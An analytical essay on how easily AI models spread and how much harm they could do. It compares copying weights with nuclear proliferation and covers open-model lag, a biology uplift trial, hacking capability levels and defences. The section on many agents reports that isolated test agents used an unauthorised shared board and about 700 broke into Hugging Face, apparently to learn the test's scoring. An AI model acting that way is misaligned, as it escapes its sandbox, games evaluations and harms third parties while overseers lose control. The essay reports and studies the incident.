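Copying the weights costs almost nothing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download them in about six hours.

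Running the model costs more, because its weights have to be held in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, one copy of a model this size needs 14 of them. At illustrative prices of $30,000 to buy a chip or $3 an hour to rent one, the hardware costs $420,000 to buy or $42 an hour to rent. One loaded copy can serve many requests at once, so the cost per user is much lower.

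Training a new model is far more expensive than copying one, and here the comparison with nuclear weapons is closest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training with uranium enrichment. Uranium ore is processed into yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor. Some steps in making chips depend on a single company, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

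Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, but they can't detect chips that way. More importantly, publishing weights has no parallel in nuclear history. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material. Someone with an AI model's weights and moderate expertise can skip the expensive training and needs only the much smaller amount of computing power required to run the model.

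*Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) draws a related distinction between using a model and building a better one. Its author once worried that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone become a leading developer. In practice, people who download a model usually can't produce a better one, since that takes far more computing power. Copying the weights therefore spreads one generation of a technology but not the ability to make the next.

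Limits on chips slow developers but do not stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly delayed releases in late 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and predicts that the current chip makers' lead will be temporary. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also reduce the cost of training a model to any given standard. Because the cost of copying AI changes, a forecaster who scores it only once will soon have an inaccurate score.

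### How far open models trail

The lag between open and closed models shows how long a new capability stays private. Estimates for 2026 range from about three to seven months, and one report suggests the lag could grow to nine.

| Source and date | Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and related skills | 6 to 7 months |
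| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Possible future lag of Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and from its later collection of results, *Open-weight models*. In the October comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had the skills that the best closed models had shown 6 to 7 months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match earlier closed models' scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

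The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The three-month figure may be too short if it relies on public tests, since some developers may have trained their models on similar questions.

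If the best closed models improve suddenly, an open model can also be only three months behind and still be much weaker. On an index that combines many tests, Tom's Hardware reports 65 points for the leading closed model and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although recent changes to the index explain part of the difference.

### How destructive a single use could be

A warhead contains its own destructive power, but an AI model does harm only through something else, such as a computer network or a laboratory. The most harm it can do depends on what it can reach and on whether the later steps succeed. In biology, AI might make it easier for more people to produce biological weapons, which are already highly destructive, rather than being the destructive technology itself.

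Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI can give an attacker information. The attacker still has to do the difficult work of obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and learning skills that are hard to put into words.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested part of this argument. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

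Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out an important effect. By a rough calculation, the ratio of the two success rates could be anywhere from about a fifth to almost three. The trial's own combined estimate is that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The trial is good evidence that those models did not make novices competent, but weak evidence about late-2026 models or trained biologists.

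The evidence of rapid change is stronger for hacking. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High by way of precaution. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model.

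These levels are a company's judgements of its own products' abilities, not of the damage they are expected to cause. A Critical model could do more harm than earlier self-spreading software did, for example by disabling power grids or hospitals, but nobody knows how much more.

OpenAI has also kept Astra's weights private. Outsiders therefore could not easily copy the most dangerous models, only less dangerous ones. In the invented formula for total harm, 10a + 10b + 20ab, a closed model that scores 1 on destructive ceiling and 0.1 on ease of copying gives 13, while an open model that scores 0.8 and 1 gives 34. If these scores are roughly right, a forecaster should worry most about the best model that people can copy, even when a better one exists.

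The separation may not last. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one will reach Astra's level around March or April 2027, or about June if the lag grows to nine months. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. These dates assume that the lag stays the same after an unusually capable closed model, but it may change.

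The same post argues that the ceiling will rise gradually enough to give a warning, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and governments will react strongly to the first small attack. According to the post, the median number of deaths in the non-state biological attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. But the post also gives the best counterargument, that such attacks are so rare that none may happen while AI is only slightly helpful. The short lag makes this worse, because a government that reacts after an attack can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

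### Many agents acting together

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an August investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

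In the incident, many skilled agents did something that one agent might not have done, which might seem to show that capability and numbers interact. Large numbers can produce such an interaction even if the agents don't cooperate. Suppose a capable agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking into a system, a weak one has a 0.001 per cent chance, and agents work independently.

| | One agent | 700 agents |
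|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001% | 0.7% |
| Capable | 0.5% | 97% |

Adding the separate effects of skill and numbers predicts a chance of about 1.2 per cent for 700 capable agents, but the true figure is 97 per cent. An equally weighted composite of one capable agent and 700 weak ones predicts only 0.6 per cent. Scale therefore creates a very large interaction when the forecaster measures the outcome as a probability. This interaction disappears on the double-logarithmic scale that also removes the interaction from a gradual limit on total deaths.

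Cooperation would be an additional effect if the agents did better together than the same number working separately. The messages make this plausible, because agents that share discoveries don't have to repeat each other's failures. But to measure it, an experimenter would have to run the same agents with and without the shared board. One incident fills only one cell of the table, capable agents in large numbers, so it can't show how much of the result came from skill, numbers or cooperation.

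The incident did not depend on copying weights, because OpenAI had started all the agents on computers it controlled. The relevant cost was that of running many agents, and someone else might be able to afford a similar number. This cost is a weak barrier to running hundreds of agents but a strong barrier to running millions. If each loaded copy of an open model the size of Kimi K3 could run 50 agents, 700 agents would need 14 copies, or 196 chips, which would cost about $590 an hour at the assumed rental price. A million agents would need 280,000 chips and cost about $840,000 an hour.

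### What a composite would forecast

The composite depends on how a forecaster scores ease of copying. Suppose AI scores 1 on destructive ceiling, while nuclear weapons and software keep their earlier scores and their 10 and 193 holders, respectively. The scores for ease of copying below are guesses, and the last column applies the invented formula for total harm.

| What counts as a copy | Ease of copying | Weight on nuclear weapons | Forecast number of states | Forecast harm | Harm under the formula |
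|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 0.50 | 102 | 10 | 40 |
| A running instance | 0.5 | 0.75 | 56 | 10 | 25 |
| A newly trained equal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 19 | 10 | 13 |

The forecast number of states falls by more than four-fifths from the first row to the last, although the technology is the same. Adding biological weapons as a third donor, scored as working weapons, changes the three forecasts only to 90, 49 and 17. The forecast of harm never changes, but the composite's error falls from 30 points to 3, so people who disagree about whether the composite fails badly may be disagreeing about what counts as a copy.

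The forecasts of 102 and 19 states are for different questions, and the record so far suggests that both are too close to the middle. Any state can already download an open-weight model, so the number of potential holders is about 193. Few countries can train a model near the frontier, and the leading models that Tom's Hardware compares all come from American or Chinese companies. However, today's open models may not be very destructive, in which case software alone would be the right donor and would forecast 193 correctly. No past case shows whether governments would still allow open release once a model was clearly dangerous, because no government has faced a highly destructive technology that people could copy for free.

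If a copy means a working instance, the score should probably reflect the cost of running the model, just as the score for printed guns reflected the cost of making the gun rather than copying the design file. But chips differ from guns because a data centre can run one model today and another tomorrow, so an attacker can rent existing equipment. The right score also depends on how the harm happens. If an attacker needs the model only once, for example to write a self-spreading program that then copies itself for free, running costs hardly matter and the score should be near 1. If the attack needs a million agents working continuously, the score should be much lower.

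### When defences copy too

The main reply to fears about the combination is that defenders can copy the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cite programs that search automatically for security flaws, which have long been far better at it than people. Attackers could download these programs too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems and could fix flaws before anyone exploited them. Google has since added language models to its own flaw-finding tools. On this view, easy copying would increase both the danger and the protection, and its net effect might be small.

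This reply is an objection to the size and perhaps the direction of the interaction, but it doesn't show that averaging past cases gives the right forecast. If defences reduce AI's effective destructive ceiling from 1 to 0.25 and ease of copying stays at 1, the formula gives 17.5 instead of 40. A composite of nuclear weapons and software still forecasts 10, so its error falls from 30 points to 7.5.

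The reply is strongest where the defence is also software, but even there it depends on how many people install that software. Suppose that 95 per cent of 10,000 organisations have fixed a flaw. A human team with time to attack 20 of them at random will break into about one. An automated attack that costs almost nothing per target can try all 10,000 and will break into 500. To limit the attack to one victim, 99.99 per cent of organisations would need the fix. The last few unprotected systems matter much more when an attack is easy to copy.

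Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They recall that teenagers once brought down major websites before defences caught up, and they think that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are now at real risk. They propose spending money on protecting these organisations, because keeping models scarce would gain a few months at most. A few months could be valuable if defenders used the time well. Companies get closed models first, so they can use them to find and fix their own security flaws before open models catch up. But a hospital with no security staff benefits little from that head start.

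Defences against biological attacks are harder to copy than software. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Free model weights do not make these measures cheaper. Every supplier has to apply them, because an attacker can go to any supplier that doesn't.
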